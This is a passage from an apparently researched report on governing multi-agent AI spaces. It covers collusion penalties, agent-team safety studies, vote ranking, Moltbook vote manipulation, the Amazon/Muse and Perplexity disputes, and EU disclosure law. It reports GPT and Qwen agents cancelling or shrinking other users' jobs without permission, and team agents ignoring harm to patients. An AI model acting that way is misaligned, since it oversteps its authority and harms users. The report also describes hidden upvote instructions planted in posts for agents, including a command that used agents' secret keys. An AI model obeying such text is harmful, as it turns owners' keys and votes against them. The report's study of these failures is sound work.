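where p is the chance of being caught, S is the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose cheating gains 10 and the host catches it 20% of the time. A penalty of 50 costs the cheater 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, which only cancels the gain, so the penalty must exceed 50. If the host also takes back the gain whenever it catches someone, a fine of just over 40 is enough, because the cheater then keeps the 10 only four times in five.

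The gain and the chance of being caught must be measured over the same period. If an agent gains 10 every round and the host checks every five rounds, the agent gains 50 between checks. If each check has a 20% chance of catching the agent, the penalty must exceed 250.

A host that sets fines as a share of profit needs to do the same calculation. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round by competing and 110 by colluding, again with a 20% chance of being caught. A fine of 35% takes 38.50 if the firm is caught, or 7.70 a round on average. That is less than the 10 gained by colluding, so collusion still pays. A fine of 75% averages 16.50 a round, which makes collusion unprofitable.

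The host can also try to catch more cheating. If it catches half of all cases instead of a fifth, the penalty in the first example only has to exceed 20. This is often better than raising the penalty, because a host can't take more than a member has at stake. An agent with a $5 deposit that can easily register again under a new name risks little more than $5, however large the official penalty is.

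Heavy penalties also make mistakes more harmful. If the host wrongly penalises 2% of honest members in each period, a penalty of 250 means honest members lose an average of 5 per period, which may be more than some of them earn. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their program to avoid false alarms, although this meant missing some collusion in the early rounds. The program also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

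All of this assumes that an agent weighs the consequences of breaking a rule. Penalties do much less to prevent harm that happens because every agent in a group expects another to check for it.

### Giving one agent the job of checking

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of Claude agents working towards a shared goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

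The two goals were incompatible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of the cases. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, each building one part of the program. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 with two less capable models.

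Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Having agents review each other's work did not solve the problem, even with instructions to check the whole program for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not help enough either.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. The specification alone brought a smaller, less consistent improvement.

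The table shows the researchers' estimates across all five models. The last column gives the share of each improvement that they could attribute to agents testing the whole program, noticing harm to patients and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
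| Team with group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

Another Claude model produced the last column by reading the agents' records and noting what they had done. In ordinary teams, agents often stayed within their own part of the job and never ran the finished program on real data. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. The safety specification did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in building their own parts.

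The evidence from a second task is weaker. Agents had to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents did, by 3 to 17 points. Combining the lead and the specification closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind. But Opus 4.7 was the only model for which diffusion of responsibility clearly accounted for part of the gap.

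The researchers tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard. More caution is not always better, since a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but costs $4,000 per patient. A company can easily appoint a safety lead in its own work channel, but the host of a forum or market would have to give one agent authority over agents that belong to other people.

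### Sharing resources among several owners

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users who needed the same limited resource. It compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The team did worse than the single agent in all four settings, even when its agents could send each other messages.

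The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. In the first two settings, the percentages are shares of the best possible value, and in the clinic, they are shares of urgent cases handled successfully.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A team lead with instructions to rank jobs by value, which beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
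| Code queue | 81% | 92% | A lead, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last item, which together raised the result to 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions, which raised the result to 95.3% |
| Group order or booking | Met a user's specific request about half as often as the single agent | | A block on completing the order until the agent had read its messages |

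With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As the group grew from 4 users to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, because nobody had the job of deciding whose work mattered most.

More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents handled 81.0% of cases successfully when they could not message each other directly, compared with 69.5% when they could. Without direct messages, they could still leave notes in the patients' records, which may have been all the communication they needed.

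In the group orders, the problem was often timing. A message such as a request for only a side dish reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent could see it before paying in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model.

The researchers then reran orders that had gone wrong. With Opus 5, trying again met the request in 45.5% of cases, and letting only a lead complete the order met it in 47.4%. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. In a separate test, written house rules against paying early or overriding other agents improved the results, but the teams still did much worse than the single agent. When a host can identify the exact step where things go wrong, making the mistake impossible may work better than forbidding or punishing it.

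A host that rewarded only total value would encourage agents to cancel other people's work. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The runs in which this happened usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario in which it didn't.

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios so that reasonable compromises were available. Their single agent also had access to every user's preferences, which is unrealistic among competitors. Two shops bidding for the same delivery slots would probably not tell one agent their budgets and deadlines. The comparison shows how much poor coordination can worsen outcomes, but using a single agent will often not be possible.

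### What ranking rewards

The ranking of posts affects every member of a forum, while most members never receive a penalty or a special duty. Ranking determines what an agent reads when it visits, and therefore what it is likely to answer.

Ranking by votes can reward early luck. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a test of this with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. The agents chose songs to recommend from a list of titles. One group saw the titles in random order, with no information about earlier choices. A second group also saw how many recommendations each song had received, and a third saw these counts with the titles in an order based on popularity. For each model, the second and third groups were each split into eight "worlds" that had no contact with each other.

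A host can use the same design to check its own ranking. If different songs win in different worlds, the winners succeeded more because of a few early recommendations than because of their quality. For a similar problem in prediction markets, Lee and colleagues suggest waiting before showing members what the others have chosen. A forum could hide vote counts for a post's first day and show new posts in random order.

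Voting can also make agents sound alike. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), agents wrote short posts and voted on them, and the votes affected what the agents saw in later rounds. Their wording became more similar as a result.

A post's position in a feed can matter far more than the number of similar posts. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated 13,835 Twitter users, each of whom saw 20 feeds of 40 posts. In ordinary feeds, news received 1.1% of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts at random positions raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. Putting two at or near the top instead raised it to 40.8%.

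Those simulated users were language models playing people. Adding news had an effect in the same direction in an earlier experiment with real people, but the researchers made no such comparison for moving news to the top. Each simulated user ran on GPT-4o-mini and processed a whole feed at once, unlike a person scrolling. The result may therefore be a better guide to how agents read a feed than to how people do, though newer models could pay more attention to posts further down.

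Redesigning a feed can also achieve less than hoped. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 simulated users, based on answers to an American election survey, who could post, repost and follow each other. Without any complicated ranking system, the network soon developed three familiar problems. About 92% of links were between users on the same political side, 10% of posts received 90% of reposts, and users with more extreme views received slightly more attention.

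The researchers then tried six changes, in five runs each. They made each change stronger than a commercial site probably would, to find out the most it could achieve.

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in order of time | The most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203 | The link between extreme views and attention became stronger |
| Show fewer widely shared posts | Attention was somewhat more equal | Political division stayed the same |
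| Show more posts from the other side | Very little | Users still mostly engaged with their own side |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links across the political divide rose from about 8% to 13%, and extreme views gained less attention | Attention was slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' biographies | Very little | All three problems remained |

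No change solved all three problems, and the two with the clearest benefits each made something else worse. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the way reposts build followings is a more basic cause than the ranking. When users repost something, more people see its author and start to follow them, which gives the author's next post a larger audience.

Their agents represented people with political loyalties. Agents on a forum like Moltbook may not divide along party lines, so the results about politics probably do not apply there. The feedback between attention and followers could also occur among agents, since it requires only members who react to what they see. A host that changes its ranking should measure several outcomes, because one can improve while another gets worse.

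### How agents game votes

Votes are useful for ranking only if they reflect what members think of a post. *The Lobster Tank*, an analysis of Moltbook's first 23 days, describes an account called thehackerman that posted "Hello all! happy to be here" 1,884 times. Each copy contained a hidden instruction for agents to upvote the post through Moltbook's programming interface.

The posts averaged 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 for the whole site. Together they still received nearly 400 upvotes, and the script cost almost nothing to run. It is unclear whether any agent obeyed the instruction, because nobody knows how many votes the same greeting would have received without it.

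*When Agents Talk* (2026) found that this account and another, Hackerclaw, published 7,179 harmful or deceptive posts on 31 January, before Moltbook introduced its puzzle for agents. A different account told agents to "Execute these 3 upvotes right now" and supplied a command that would use each agent's own secret key.

Exploiting the flaw in Moltbook's voting system worked far better than asking for votes. According to *The Lobster Tank*, the account with the most karma had about 235,000 but only 53 upvotes on its posts. It was one of 39 accounts with nearly identical names. The two numbers are close for ordinary members, and even the well-known agent eudaemon_0 had 8,308 karma and 8,022 upvotes. A host could catch this kind of fraud by recalculating every score from the stored votes each night and checking any account whose karma differs from the result by more than, say, 20%.

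That check would miss a group of accounts whose votes are all technically valid. *MoltGraph* (2026) explains how such a group can promote a post by commenting within minutes of each other to make the discussion look lively, upvoting the post to raise its rank, and spreading it to other communities. To find such groups, a host has to look for accounts that repeatedly act together. Giving each owner one vote would also limit the damage, as long as the host can tell owners apart.

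Other members' votes provide limited defence. Zhang and colleagues found that posts about cryptocurrency received lower scores than other posts on Moltbook, but more than half of all posts in their data still contained a word related to cryptocurrency. Low scores are a weak penalty for an account that can easily post again.

Agents also rarely downvote posts, whereas downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Moltbook could try to change this through its instruction file, for example by asking each agent to look for spam among the first ten posts it reads and downvote it. But a dishonest group could then use downvotes to bury its competitors' posts.

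### A plan for a whole set of institutions

Each of these measures deals with one problem, while *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) sets out everything that a large, open society of agents might need. It builds on the work of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that a lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each task into four smaller ones, which gives 16 institutions.

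Ruan would build most of them in four stages. The first would create a constitution that software can read and a membership system. Members who broke the rules would first get a warning, then slower access, then suspension, and finally removal and the loss of a deposit. The second stage would add tests for new agents, skill certificates and continuous monitoring of behaviour. The third would provide appeals and a formal way to propose new rules, and the fourth would manage shared money and technical standards.

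People would have a role at several points. The constitution would give owners the right to see what is happening, seek a remedy and override agents. Monitoring software would regularly sample what agents do and compare it with the society's written values. If behaviour moved too far from those values, people would review the case. Only a process that includes people could revise the values. A human panel would also hear difficult appeals.

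Human reviewers' workload would depend heavily on the software's accuracy. If the software checked Moltbook's roughly 10,000 posts a day and wrongly flagged 1%, reviewers would face about 100 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take more than eight hours, not counting time spent on real problems.

Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, but Ruan used it as a checklist for OpenClaw and the services around it, including Moltbook and ClawHub. Two researchers looked for public evidence of 64 functions, four for each institution, as of March 2026. They found evidence of 12, or 19%. Nine of these were basic technical infrastructure and three were working procedures. They found no formal links between the institutions and no written values behind them. Stricter scoring would lower the total to 11 functions, while more generous scoring would raise it to 19.

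This count shows how far the OpenClaw world was from Ruan's design, but not whether the design would make that world safer. Ruan describes the 16 institutions as a way to organise the problem and accepts that another theory would produce a different list. The plan's strongest experimental support is the collusion study Ruan cites, which tested monitoring and penalties in a two-firm market. Most of the other institutions have no comparable evidence.

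The ClawHavoc attack shows why Ruan wants penalties that attach to a lasting identity. Someone published 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, and OpenClaw's developers responded by working with a virus-scanning service and hiding suspicious skills. According to Ruan, the attacker lost neither money nor standing. Attackers who face no penalty are not deterred, even if they are certain to be caught.

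Ruan also warns that a partly built system can be worse than none, for example if it can expel agents but gives them no way to appeal. The proposed order creates this risk because it introduces penalties in the first stage and appeals only in the third. A host could avoid the risk by offering a simple appeal from the start, such as having a person review every suspension longer than a day.

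## Who can make the rules hold

A host can enforce rules only within its own space. Model developers, makers of agent software, protocol bodies, ordinary websites and governments can also restrict agents, because each controls something that agents or their owners need. Owners can often find substitutes, but some of these things are much harder to replace than others.

| Party | What it can refuse or require | How an owner can go elsewhere |
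|---|---|---|
| Host | Close accounts, limit activity, keep records or shut the space | Join another space or start one |
| Model developer | Cut off a customer or train the model to decline some requests | Rent another model or download an open-weight one |
| Maker of agent software | Choose the default settings and remove dangerous add-ons from its library | Change the settings or install other software |
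| Protocol body | Decide what a message or an agent card must contain | Keep the old version or use another protocol |
| Ordinary website | Block agents, make them identify themselves, charge them or sue | Use another site or disguise the agent |
| Government | Require disclosure, impose fines or order a shutdown | Move abroad or escape notice |

A host can act fastest. When Moltbook reset every key after its security breach, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Makers of agent software can influence behavior less visibly, through default settings. If OpenClaw's developers shipped its timer switched off, many owners would probably never turn it on.

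The Linux Foundation has controlled the Agent2Agent protocol since June 2025, now through its Agentic AI Foundation. It could require every agent card to name an owner, but it cannot disconnect an agent. A company that disliked the change could keep using the old version and would lose contact only with agents that required the new one. The requirement would therefore work only if large companies refused to deal with agents that named no owner.

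Governments can enforce rules against people, who are harder to replace than a model or a forum. Even if no host or developer can stop two landlords' agents from fixing rents, a court can fine the landlords once somebody discovers the agreement.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, 12 days after its release. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violated Amazon's conditions of use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

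Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. This partly answers the complaint about passwords but does not address identification.

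Amazon also has money at stake, because an agent could bypass the advertisements that bring it $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that the two companies were negotiating a way to connect Muse to Amazon's store. The main issues were advertising and search results, and it was unclear whether the companies would agree. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has not ruled out admitting outside agents but wants a "fair exchange of value".

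### What the courts have decided

Amazon had already sued another company, Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August.

The main question in the case was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, quoted this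 passage.

The ruling is too narrow to establish a general right to use agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that it concerns a preliminary order and only two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. OpenClaw, like Comet, runs on the owner's computer, but an agent that browses from a company's data centre might not get the same protection.

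On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Because the August ruling depended on how the assistant works, a dispute about those facts could still matter.

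*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Amazon can also set rules through its terms of service. It could close the account of a customer who breaks them, but suing thousands of shoppers one by one would be impractical. For now, software that detects and blocks agents probably protects a website better than the courts do.

Under the court's reasoning, if an agent is only a tool, hacking law may treat a person as the visitor even on Moltbook. The forum's ban on human posts would then be a rule about which tools people may use, and the host would have to enforce it through its terms of service and software.

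### Do blocks push agents into their own spaces?

Some blocked agents try to get back in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take over a browser where the user is already logged in, or use login cookies the user supplies. The head of product at X has threatened to ban users who experiment with this kind of automation.

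Agents that Amazon blocks can go to shops that accept them. Walmart and Shopify, for example, are working with Meta on a standard way for personal agents to deal with companies. But a new market for agents would not replace Amazon unless sellers brought their goods there. Meeting other blocked agents would not help an agent buy a book that only Amazon stocks.

Blocks therefore seem more likely to lead to separate entrances to existing businesses than to independent spaces. The Amazon talks are partly about how Muse would connect to the store. An official connection could look much like an agent-only storefront, since people would have no reason to use it. But Amazon would own it and decide which agents could enter.

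Whether a shop keeps blocking agents depends on how many sales it loses by doing so. Suppose it earns $10 on each sale, plus $3 from advertisements when a person visits. If it admits agents, it earns $10 per purchase. If it blocks them, it earns $13 from each customer who comes in person and nothing from those who go elsewhere. Blocking earns the shop less than admitting agents if more than 3 in 13 of these customers, or about 23%, go elsewhere.

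Jassy told investors in October that few customers were buying through outside agents. In a 2025 forecast cited by Herrera, Morgan Stanley put agents' share of US online shopping at 10% to 20% by 2030. If that forecast is right, blocking agents will become much more expensive, at least for shops whose customers can easily find the same goods elsewhere.

### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues argue that decisions about access should not be left to private fights of this kind. They propose three principles:

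- **Delegation:** people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- **Transparency:** platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show who authorised them.
- **Proportional restriction:** a platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, by the least restrictive means that works, and at a cost that does not exceed the benefit.

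The argument for delegation is that an agent only exercises its owner's rights. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a browser, and argue that a website should not refuse customers because of the browser they choose. They accept that a platform may stop people from lending an account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. But they argue that an AI agent gains no private benefit and would never have been a customer.

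The comparison between an agent and a browser is weaker when the agent's supplier has its own interests. Meta, for example, plans to charge businesses when Muse completes a sale, so it benefits from access to a shop. The comparison is stronger for an agent that runs on the owner's computer and earns its developer nothing from the purchase.

The principles favour neither company completely in the Muse dispute. If Amazon is right that Muse does not identify itself, Muse fails the transparency test, whereas Amazon openly told shoppers in its message that it was blocking the agent. A risk to passwords would justify a restriction, but Amazon could require a safer way to log in instead of banning Muse. Pattison and colleagues consider lost advertising a doubtful reason for a ban, because people may already use ad blockers.

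Website owners have several objections:

- **Cost:** platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one request may create 20 times as much traffic as a person. The proposal lets websites restrict agents because of such costs, if they can show them.
- **Lost income:** agents may never load the advertisements that pay for a site. Pattison and colleagues suggest licensing deals and very small payments by agents, but concede that these may not develop quickly enough for independent publishers.
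- **Scraping:** programs that collect training data could pose as personal agents. On sites protected by the security company Cloudflare, they produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. Requiring agents to identify themselves would let a site block those that don't.
- **Ownership:** websites pay for their servers and do not want a duty to help rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that companies generally have no such duty. Pattison and colleagues want legislators to change the law and point out that it already protects screen readers, which also change how a person uses a site.

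The proposal also allows some spaces to keep agents out. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed it, the agent admitted it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept this decision because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers. The proposal would also let a human support group exclude agents, but it treats such spaces as exceptions that need a concrete justification.

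The principles do less for people who want to take part in person, because they protect only a customer's choice to send an agent. A company could satisfy all three principles while serving customers only through their agents, which would shut out anyone who didn't have one.

Pattison and colleagues propose using existing US consumer law against hidden blocks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices that affect what consumers buy, such as selling a subscription as full access while secretly slowing the subscriber's agent. It can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid. It probably cannot create a general right of access, because courts have recently struck down some of its major rules.

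Competition law might apply if a platform redesigned its site only to keep out rival agents, with no benefit to users. But the platform would probably answer that it was choosing whom to deal with, which *Trinko* generally allows. Pattison and colleagues therefore prefer new legislation, beginning with disclosure and common ways for agents to identify themselves.

### What the law covers in December 2026

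The European Union has the most specific rules. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four disclosure duties, three of which could matter for agents. The duties apply to providers, who supply AI systems under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

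| Duty | Who must comply | Does it reach agents that deal only with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | No, because a person must be involved directly |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | Apparently, because the duty depends on the content and not on the reader |
| Disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | Only if they publish such material |

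The duty in the first row applies only to systems intended for direct interaction with a person, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It would not cover a buying agent that messages only sellers' agents. The duty is much more likely to apply on a forum that people and agents share, and the law firm William Fry lists bots on social networks among the Commission's examples. People who only watch Moltbook probably do not interact with its agents directly.

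The marking duty is the most relevant to agent-only spaces. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Some uses, such as spelling and grammar correction, are exempt. A mark shows that a machine produced a text, but not which owner authorised it or whether the agent was telling the truth.

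These duties mostly do not apply to forum hosts and hobbyists. A host that only passes on what other people's agents write is not a deployer, although the Commission encourages it to preserve any marks. An owner who runs an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer either. A political campaign that had agents publish unreviewed articles on a public forum could be a deployer, because it would be using the agents professionally to inform the public.

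The United States had no comparable law on agents' access to websites when Pattison and colleagues surveyed its laws in July 2026. Federal documents had only just begun to mention agents, with references in a defence act and a congressional spending report, and the researchers knew of no state law that mentioned them. In June, Senator Mark Warner had published a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act with aims similar to the researchers' proposals. These efforts mainly concern agents that visit other companies' services, not what agents do among themselves.

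General laws can still apply when two agents deal only with each other. Fraud, for example, is still illegal when software writes the messages. But it is hard to detect, because disclosure rules that apply only when an agent contacts a person don't require any disclosure between agents.

### One company's network or an open one

Meta's plan for a network of Muse agents would give Meta many of these powers. The company would be the host, the developer and the maker of the software, and could also set the protocol. In an open network, different companies would hold these powers, and some would belong to nobody.

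A closed network makes it easier to find out who is responsible. If one Muse agent cheated another, Meta could identify both owners and would probably have a record of the exchange. In an open network, two suppliers and a host might each hold part of the record, possibly in different countries.

Holding a single responsible company to account may still take years. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about a decade earlier. Meta said it would appeal. Yildirim also reports that Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without reducing Mark Zuckerberg's power over the company. Shareholders who disliked how Meta ran the network could do little to change it.

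Owners can switch suppliers more easily in an open network because they can still reach the same agents. Someone who leaves Muse could lose the network and the agent's memory of past tasks. According to researchers cited by Yildirim, Muse keeps detailed files on every person in a user's life. A right to take such files to another supplier would make it easier to leave, but using it would also give the new supplier information about people who never agreed to either service.

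The owner's power to shut things down is both the main advantage and the main danger of a closed network. When Meta found a flaw that let hackers take over Muse accounts, it could fix the software centrally. If an open network had 1,000 hosts and 95% of them fixed a similar flaw within a day, 50 would still be vulnerable, and nobody could switch them all off. But the owner of a closed network can also use its power to remove a competitor's agents or close a space its members want to keep.

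An open network could gain some of this protection if its hosts shared lists of stolen keys and agreed to refuse them. Each host would still decide for itself, so a mistaken entry would not necessarily remove an agent everywhere, but the network would also act more slowly against a real attack.

### What remains out of reach

A space is hardest to control from outside when its owner runs an open-weight model and hosts the forum on the same private computer. In that case, there may be no company that even has a record of what the agents write.

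Marks on generated text may not survive when an owner has full control of the model. William Fry reports that the Commission encourages developers to build marking into the model itself, even where the law does not require it. This would help when others build products on the model, but an owner with full control could try to remove the marks or choose a model without any.

Such a space still depends on others when its agents act outside it. If 20 agents on a home server only write poems for each other, nobody has much reason to intervene. But if they start buying tickets to resell, they need a shop that will sell to them and a company that will process the payments. Either business can refuse without knowing what the agents wrote to each other.

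Agents can contribute to some harms without any further contact with the outside. The landlords' agents could agree on a rent in private, and the landlords could then type the new price into ordinary contracts themselves. No outside check on agents would detect this. An investigator would have to start from the rents, and a court would then have to order the landlords to hand over any records they had kept.
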